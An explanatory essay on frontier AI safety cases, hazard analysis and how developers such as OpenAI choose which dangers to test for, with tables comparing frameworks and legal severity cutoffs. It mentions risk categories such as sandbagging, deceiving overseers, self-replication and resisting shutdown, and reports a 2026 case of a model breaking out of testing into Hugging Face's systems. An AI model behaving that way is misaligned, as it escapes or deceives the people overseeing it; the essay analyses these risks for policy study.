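# Developer-chosen threat models and systematic hazard analysis in frontier AI assurance

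## What safety cases, hazards and threat models are

"Frontier AI" usually means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for a few catastrophic dangers, typically help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model. They then use the results and any safeguards they have added to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals also have to argue that what they build is safe, but they start from a description of the system and its use, then identify the dangers through a set procedure called hazard analysis. Since about 2024, people in AI have borrowed many of these engineers' terms, sometimes with different meanings.

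### Safety cases

The standard definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which sets rules for the Ministry's contractors. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must conclude that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment.

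That last condition matters because nobody can show that a system is safe in general. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. It approves software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Using the same autopilot code in a different aeroplane requires a new safety argument.

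*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its operating context, meaning who uses it, how, and with what safeguards. The objectives define how safe the system must be, for instance by setting a ceiling on the yearly probability of a fatal accident. The arguments connect the evidence (test results, analyses, expert judgement) to the objectives, and the system is presumed unsafe until they succeed. A company that shows only that it ran the best available tests has not yet made a safety case, because it has described its process without showing that the system meets the objectives.

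According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases first appeared formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Elsewhere in energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount how a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, since a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Safety cases have since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose own method of hazard analysis is discussed below, have long warned that a weak safety case can give false assurance.

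### The steps that lead to the argument

Most of the work in a safety case goes on underneath the argument. Standards differ in how they cut it up, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Scope the system. Decide what lies inside its boundary, who is likely to use it and for what. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse": use that the supplier did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes easy to predict.
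2. Identify the hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence tells contractors to find all of them, from all credible causes, by a systematic process that they can justify. They must consider human error, electronic intrusion and the unwanted effects of parts that are working normally. For a novel technology they must also consider ways of failing that nobody has seen before.
3. Assess the risk from each hazard, in numbers where that is practicable and by justified judgement where it is not.
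4. Reduce the risk. Eliminating the hazard comes first in the order of preference. Substitution and engineering controls come next, and procedures, protective clothing and monitoring come after those.
5. Accept the risk that remains, or refuse it. The British test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. In defence work only a named accountable person may make that judgement.
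6. Argue, in the safety case, that all this has left the system safe enough.

The argument depends on the other steps, but work on it starts before they are finished. Under the guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the safety case begins at the concept stage, while a project is still setting its requirements, so that it can influence the design. The steps are also repeated. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers add a fire suppression system to protect an aircraft's electronics bay, then must ask what happens when that system fails.

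Steps 3 to 6 use the list of hazards from step 2. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody estimates its risk or designs a safeguard against it, and the finished argument does not mention it. The ISO/IEC definition of "safe" has the same limit, since it means being protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in verification, the stage at which engineers check that the finished system meets its safety requirements. The failures have come from requirements that did not cover the hazards. They cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor. This is a summary by two experienced engineers and not a count of accidents, but it suggests that the hard part of making a system safe is knowing what to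 protect against.

### Two meanings of "hazard"

ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk, in their definition, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once it does.

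System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding danger in how a system's parts control one another, defines hazards differently. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, which are outcomes that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, pollution, a failed mission or leaked information. It then defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment.

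A hazard must be something that the designers or operators can control. A release of radioactive material from a power plant counts, but the wind that carries it towards a city does not. A hazard must also be a state that the system should never be in. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, even though flight can end in a crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

A gas cooker shows how the two definitions differ. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the gas is a hazard because it is a potential source of harm. The hazardous event is a leak that catches fire, the hazardous situation is a cook standing in the kitchen, and the harm is the cook's burns. Under the STPA definition, the hazard is unburnt gas collecting in the room. The gas in the pipe is not a hazard, because the cooker needs it to work. Whether the collected gas hurts anyone depends on a spark from a light switch.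 The cooker's designer cannot control that, so the analyst assumes the spark will happen. A worn rubber seal is a possible cause of the hazard, not a hazard itself. Another possible cause is someone turning the knob and forgetting to light the ring, which fills the kitchen with gas even though no part of the cooker has broken.

The choice of definition changes what an analyst records as a hazard of an AI model. Detailed knowledge of virology is plausibly a hazard in the ISO/IEC sense. It is hard to call that knowledge a hazard in the STPA sense if the developer sells the model to biologists, who need the model to have it. An STPA hazard would have to be a state worth preventing, such as the model giving a user working instructions for a weapon.

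### Threat models and threat domains

Threat modelling comes from computer security, where the typical concern is a person who intends harm. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles for security practitioners, describes it as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. Most current approaches follow the four questions in Shostack's *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024): what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did the job well. In computer security, then, threat modelling begins with the system, much as hazard analysis does.

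A threat model in this tradition usually has an adversary, a target and a path from one to the other. For an online shop, the adversary might be a thief, the target the database of customers' card numbers, and the path an employee who types a password into a fake login page. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* uses the word "threat" for an action that can cause harm. Its example is that anyone can connect to a program's interface and run commands without proving who they are. The guide notes that some security specialists also use the word for the attacker.

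The online shop is the thing under attack, whereas in AI safety the model is more often the attacker's tool, or the attacker. A threat model in AI safety describes how a particular actor, or the model itself, could cause a particular serious harm. For example, a person with some laboratory training but no experience of weapons uses a model to get past the steps where he would otherwise fail, then makes a known pathogen and releases it. Or a model that a company uses to work on the company's software copies itself to a computer outside the company's control. Feakins and colleagues liken the AI researchers' "threat model" to ISO/IEC's "hazardous event". The comparison is inexact, because a hazardous event is a single occurrence and a threat model describes a whole route to harm.

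A threat domain is much broader than a threat model. The domain "biological weapons" contains many threat models, from the lone amateur to the state laboratory, and these can call for different tests. An AI model that corrects a beginner's mistakes might help the amateur a lot but hardly help the laboratory, which would have more use for original research. A company that says it has tested for biological risk has named only the domain, so readers cannot tell which routes to harm the tests would have caught.

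### What developers publish, and how safety cases reached AI

Frontier developers publish several kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its most capable models. It names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, sets capability thresholds (levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary), and describes what those safeguards might be. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports what the tests found and how the developer responded. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgement of the danger its models pose and the reasoning behind it.

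None of these is automatically a safety case, although each may supply material for one. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must show that a model stays below the thresholds in the company's framework and must also justify the framework itself. That means explaining why those thresholds are the right ones and why a model below them is safe enough to release in the way the company has chosen.

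Safety cases quickly became part of AI policy. In 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and by October four developers had published them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Magic. Two influential papers on safety cases for advanced AI also appeared that year, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues. Both supported the use of safety cases by citing their record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme. The institute's researchers then wrote trial versions, or "sketches". One is an argument that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Another concerns AI control, meaning safeguards intended to hold even if the model works against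 them. By 2025 the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science, was using the definitions from the Clymer and Buhl papers.

Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument. Its objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried, and it is broken down into a set of capabilities that the model must be shown to lack. Hazard identification appears as one item of evidence, a report on how the developer identified the risks, with outside verification. The argument depends heavily on this item, because if the developer missed a risk, the list may omit a dangerous capability. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case of this kind would be sound.

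### The dispute

Safety engineers have objected that the dangers in these documents were picked when they should have been derived. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, make this objection to AI safety cases in particular. Bloomfield and Rushby made a broader complaint at a conference that the UK institute held in November 2024. They argued that the companies' commitments focused on catastrophes that malicious users might cause with future systems and overlooked harm that requires no malice. Their examples include unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, worse work caused by systems that are not very good, and a flood of mediocre information that erodes trust in institutions.

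Developers and many AI safety researchers argue that picking threat models is the only workable way to start. Hazard analysis needs a description of how the system will be used, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. Buhl and colleagues expect that the operating context will often be a widespread release that lets many people use the model in open-ended ways.

The engineers Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional approach is difficult to apply when nobody knows what environment a model will run in or what other components will surround it. They would leave the early steps, including hazard analysis, to the companies that build applications on the model, and would ask the model's developer which general claims about it would be most useful to those companies.

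## How AI developers choose the dangers they test for

OpenAI tests its major models for three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself). Each had to meet five criteria in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Other developers also imagine how disasters could happen and use those scenarios to draw up a short list of capabilities, but their lists differ, and one company may drop a danger that another adds.

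### From a worry to a test result

OpenAI finds candidate dangers through a "holistic risk assessment". Its staff draw on their own research and, where they think it appropriate, on advice from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. They also consider what laws and official policies require. OpenAI's framework lists these sources but gives no procedure for using them to choose candidates, so an outsider cannot repeat the assessment or see every danger the company considered and dropped.

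OpenAI then applies its criteria. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", the company's term for a threat domain that it tests for, if it creates a risk that is:

- *plausible*, meaning that someone can trace a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm;
- *measurable*, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- *severe*, meaning that at least one plausible threat model ends in harm above the company's severity cutoff, which it puts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
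- *net new*, meaning that nobody could already cause the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021;
- *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure would put it right.

For each domain that passes, staff write a threat model and derive capability thresholds from it. One threat model in biology and chemistry concerns a "novice" trying to make a known agent. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives this person meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can use connected equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.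 High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI bases its tests on what a novice would have to do to make a biological weapon. It divides the process into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has specialists write questions about the sensitive knowledge each stage requires, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker might achieve the same conditions. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

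Most of these tests are automated, and each has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI can then check the automated results through slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside specialists. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that also approves the threat models, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI classified the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

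The choice of tests can narrow a domain. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in a single category, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. A model's rating for the category may therefore depend mainly on how well it does at biology.

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI does another round of threat modelling for the planned release. Staff identify plausible ways the harm could occur in that release, through either a malicious user or a model acting against its developer's wishes, and match each with safeguards. This step is the part of the process closest to safety engineers' hazard analysis because it examines a system in its setting, but staff do it only for dangers already on OpenAI's list of what to test for.

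### What the criteria keep off the list

Because a risk must be measurable to be listed, its inclusion depends partly on what can currently be tested. For example, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological capabilities until April 2025, when it moved them to a secondary list of "Research Categories". It pointed out that a bomb-maker needs classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is low, but the secrecy is only a reason to think that OpenAI is badly placed to measure it. The company said it would consult the US government about how to do so.

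The "net new" test excludes fewer dangers than its name suggests, because a known danger can pass if the money or skill it requires falls sharply. Biological weapons existed long before 2021, but an amateur who could make one would be new, and so would a state programme that could make one for a tenth of the money.

The last criterion excludes more, because harm that builds up slowly and that society could still repair does not qualify, however many people it affects. Several of the dangers that Bloomfield and Rushby accused the companies of overlooking, such as unemployment and a gradual loss of trust in institutions, would probably fail this criterion. Some would also fail on measurability, since it is hard to imagine how testing a single model before release could measure the effect its millions of users will have on public trust.

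The Research Categories catch some of what the criteria leave out. Besides nuclear and radiological threats there are four:

- *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down;
- *sandbagging*, or performing differently in a safety test from how it would in real use;
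- *undermining safeguards*, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it.

OpenAI promises to research these and to develop their threat models, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. They can still affect a release. For instance, if a model is rated High in a tracked domain, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend.

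In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was one of several incidents that year in which models from leading developers escaped their enclosures during testing. OpenAI had foreseen something like this, warning in the 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. But the safeguards against misalignment that the High cyber threshold called for applied to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools. The company had listed cyber as a dangerous domain, but it seems to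 have underestimated the danger in one setting, its own research computers.

In that August post, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite prompted by models approaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI announced no new criteria or domains. On 1 September it rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattack, the first model to receive that rating, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked the decision to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had said in that framework that it expected to publish an update before any model reached that level. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases and a safety review between stages of development. These may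 change how OpenAI argues that a model is safe, but it still appears to use the five 2025 criteria to decide which dangers to track.

### How other developers' lists compare

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of its criteria. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the events that could produce them. One such outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For this outcome, Meta lists threat scenarios, such as a small cell of these people becoming able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. It then sets its thresholds according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta says it will stop development if a model crosses the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Because Meta derives its scenarios and thresholds from the outcomes it lists,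 it has none for an outcome that nobody thought of.

Google DeepMind's staff first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. This gives testers specific capabilities to look for, but the choice depends on which routes to harm the staff foresee.

These descriptions come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares passages from twelve companies' frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer, but its comparison is mostly quotation and does not score the frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies use capability thresholds, all except Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

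The table follows METR's December 2025 comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version listed here. The last row adds OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control or autonomy | Manipulation | Other |
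|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | – | – | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Misalignment | Yes | – |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication | – | – |
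| Meta | Chemical, biological | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | – | – |
| Naver | Biochemical | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | – | – | Yes | Unlawful discrimination at scale |
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | CBRN | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | Yes | – |

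The companies agree most about weapons and cyberattack. They are more divided about whether a model could cause a catastrophe by itself, and Meta and G42 list only dangers that involve a person misusing the model. Cohere's list is quite different from the rest because it includes discriminatory output and insecure code, which can do harm in everyday business use without a catastrophe and often without ill intent. NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on what the model is for. Cohere and NVIDIA therefore take some account of the operating context, although neither list amounts to a hazard analysis.

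Developers that agree on a domain can also disagree about the threat model. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic set a threshold at models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. OpenAI considers a novice with a similar background, but its threshold covers only creating the CBRN agent, and it measures the model's help against the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind considers actors with low to medium resources and asks how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. G42 considers an individual with only introductory biology. Microsoft rates meaningful help to a moderately skilled person as "high" and reserves "critical" for models that make a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person.

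A model could cross one of these thresholds and stay below another. For example, a model that was excellent at explaining how to grow a pathogen but useless for planning its release might reach OpenAI's High level, but someone could still argue that it fell short of Anthropic's threshold under the older wording.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and partly returned

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the capabilities it tracked. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 version, explaining that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed societal solutions. It said it would instead address them through rules against using its products to manipulate political views, investigation of influence operations, continued research on how models affect people, and support for laws on labelling the origin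 of AI-generated content.

These reasons concern the kind of harm that persuasion causes and where someone could best prevent it; none is a finding that models are bad at persuading people. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety and security experts, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others voicing concern. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas and warned that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

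Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, while another leading company's framework excluded it. The version of DeepMind's framework that METR compared lists manipulation alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattack.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought the subject back in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework covers the four risks on the fixed list in the EU's code of practice, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines this here as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. For the other three risks (cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control), it describes three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", gives no tiers, and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It still thinks monitoring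 after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

That view is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm depends on how many accounts a group runs and whom it reaches. A laboratory test of whether one conversation changes one person's mind could miss most of that harm. Manipulation is therefore back on a published list, but with no capability level at which OpenAI must act. The older framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, still leaves persuasion out.

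### How the frameworks score on finding risks

METR's comparison shows which dangers the companies listed but does not assess how well they looked for others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to assess this for the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, they scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria from a proposal by Campos and others, which adapts practices in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

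Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
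| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification has the lowest median score. It covers three activities: classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how a risk turns into harm. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they worked from categories fixed in advance and described no process for detecting new ones. Even a company that copied the best of its competitors would score less than half marks in risk identification, which makes the low scores harder to blame on a few careless companies. In governance, much better practice already exists in the industry, but most companies have not adopted it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while parts of risk assessment for AI still have to be invented.

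OpenAI's 2023 framework included a process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version has no section devoted to this, although the company's holistic assessment and Research Categories may partly serve the same purpose.

The study also found that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check. Companies often said that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who would have the final say. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Outsiders who cannot see how much risk a company accepts cannot reliably judge whether its list of dangers is long enough.

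Stelling and colleagues graded companies' public commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The criteria are also partly their own, since Campos co-wrote the study. A score near zero for unknown risks means that a company has made almost no public commitment to search for them, but it does not show that the company has missed a danger. Full marks would not rule out missed dangers either, because the study's criteria for unknown risks rely mainly on open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model freely for bad behaviour. This can reveal unexpected problems, but it leaves out the people and machines around the model.

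### Why the lists are short

OpenAI says it sets a high bar for including dangers in its framework because it believes only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. It argues that this gives the worst dangers attention in proportion to their size. The company adds that its other policies deal with many lesser harms, so leaving a danger out of the framework does not mean ignoring it.

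The structure of the frameworks also shows a practical reason to test for a few specific dangers. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure, but they cannot measure "harm to society". Companies release models often, and OpenAI wants tests that it can repeat quickly for each one. Every extra domain needs a threat model, specialists to write the tests, and evidence that the test scores are related to the harm.

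A commitment also needs a threshold that determines when it applies. Most frameworks promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will add specific safeguards, and stronger versions promise to stop if the developer cannot add them. A threshold worked, at least in part, in the case of OpenAI's Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI then imposed stricter security and monitoring, and reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. A general promise to be careful about hacking probably would not have led to such specific action. California law also requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could cause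 a catastrophe.

These are good reasons to attach formal commitments to a few measurable capabilities, but weaker reasons to consider only a few dangers. A developer could search widely, publish what it found, and explain for each danger whether it had set a threshold, chosen another safeguard or decided to do nothing yet. OpenAI already does a little of this with its Research Categories, and its handling of manipulation shows that a company can acknowledge a risk before it knows how to test for it. Such a list would take more work to produce and would contain many entries without a test, but outsiders could see which dangers the company had left out and argue about its reasons.

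## Severity cutoffs and the harms that fall below them

OpenAI lists a danger only if a plausible threat model ends in "severe harm", which the company defines numerically. Other developers use similar phrases without numbers, and two American states have written numerical cutoffs into law. Ordinary products mostly kill people one or two at a time, and these cutoffs exclude harms on that scale.

### Where developers and lawmakers put the line

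The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, covered risks of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or of death or severe harm to "many individuals", but did not specify how many. The 2025 version changed "many" to thousands.

For legal purposes, OpenAI uses a much lower cutoff in its Frontier Governance Framework, set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares SB 53 with New York's law.

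New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher cutoff. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it concerned "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. Lawmakers then amended the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the new definition, and Wiley's client note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes it as similar to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

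The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than setting a numerical cutoff, and leaves statutory thresholds to separate compliance documents. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "severe" harm and Meta's 2025 framework to "catastrophic" outcomes, also without a figure.

| Document | Deaths and injuries | Money | Single incident only? |
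|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No figure; examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No figure | No |
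| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | "Severe" harm, no figure | No figure | No |
| Meta (2025) | "Catastrophic" outcomes, no figure | No figure | No |
| California, SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | Yes |

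OpenAI's older framework sets its severity cutoff at least 200 times higher for money than its compliance framework does, and at least 40 times higher for deaths if "thousands" means at least 2,000. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and destroyed $5 billion of property would meet the compliance framework's cutoff but fall short of "severe harm" in the older framework, which sets out when OpenAI should halt development. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The compliance framework says that systemic risk "includes" harms of the size it specifies, so smaller harms could also qualify.

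The definitions in the two state laws also require that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Harm from bad medical advice that a model gave to thousands of people would probably not meet either definition, however many died.

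New York's amendment seems to have widened the law by halving the number of people who must be harmed, and narrowed it by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. Skadden's summary of the original wording does not mention a single-incident condition. The definition also limits the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements, which covers only what developers say about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. A misleading statement about a smaller harm would be illegal only if it broke some other law.

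OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require harm to come from a single incident, but it does require harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Read literally, this criterion could cover 2,000 deaths scattered over a year, because death is irremediable. OpenAI has not used it this way, and all three of its tracked domains concern weapons, attacks or a runaway acceleration of AI research.

### What a single-incident rule leaves out

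A cutoff of 50 victims in a "single incident" can exclude harms that kill far more people in total. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and each year it causes one death for every ten million users. That makes 100 deaths a year, or 1,000 in a decade, but each death is a separate incident with one victim, so none meets the cutoff.

Suppose the same model also brings a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The attack is far above the cutoff, but its expected toll (probability multiplied by deaths) is 10 deaths a year. A company that tested only for the attack would be working on the smaller of the two problems, at least by this measure.

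Assuming a deadlier attack easily reverses the result. If the attack would kill ten million people, its expected toll at the same probability is 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the toll from the scattered deaths.

| Danger | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Above a 50-death, single-incident cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered deaths | Near certain | 100, one at a time | 100 | No |
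| Attack | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Much worse attack | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | Yes |
| The same, but less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | Yes |

The larger figures are plausible by the developers' own standards. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has caused about seven million officially reported deaths. An event of that size with a yearly probability of about 1 in 70,000 would match the 100 scattered deaths in expected deaths. Someone who thinks advanced models make such an event even slightly more likely than that has a good reason to work on it first.

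With enough data, researchers could estimate the scattered deaths from experience, but the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic is a matter of judgement. Two careful people's estimates of it could differ by a factor of 100, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

Multiplying likelihood by severity stops being useful for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Every smaller harm would then count for nothing by comparison.

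### How safety engineers count small, frequent harms

Engineers in older industries use two measures to cover both kinds of danger. *Individual risk* is the yearly probability that a particular person dies. *Societal risk* concerns the probability of a single event that kills many people.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found quantitative risk analysis. Starr described it in terms of social cost. For an individual, each further day of disability adds more to that cost than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, even though both total 365 days.

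Starr also proposed an upper limit and a lower design target for the risk from nuclear power. The upper limit was about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. The design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone runs from natural hazards. The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives this target both as 10<sup>-8</sup> and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is 10<sup>-7</sup>, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

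British nuclear regulators use a similar range. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

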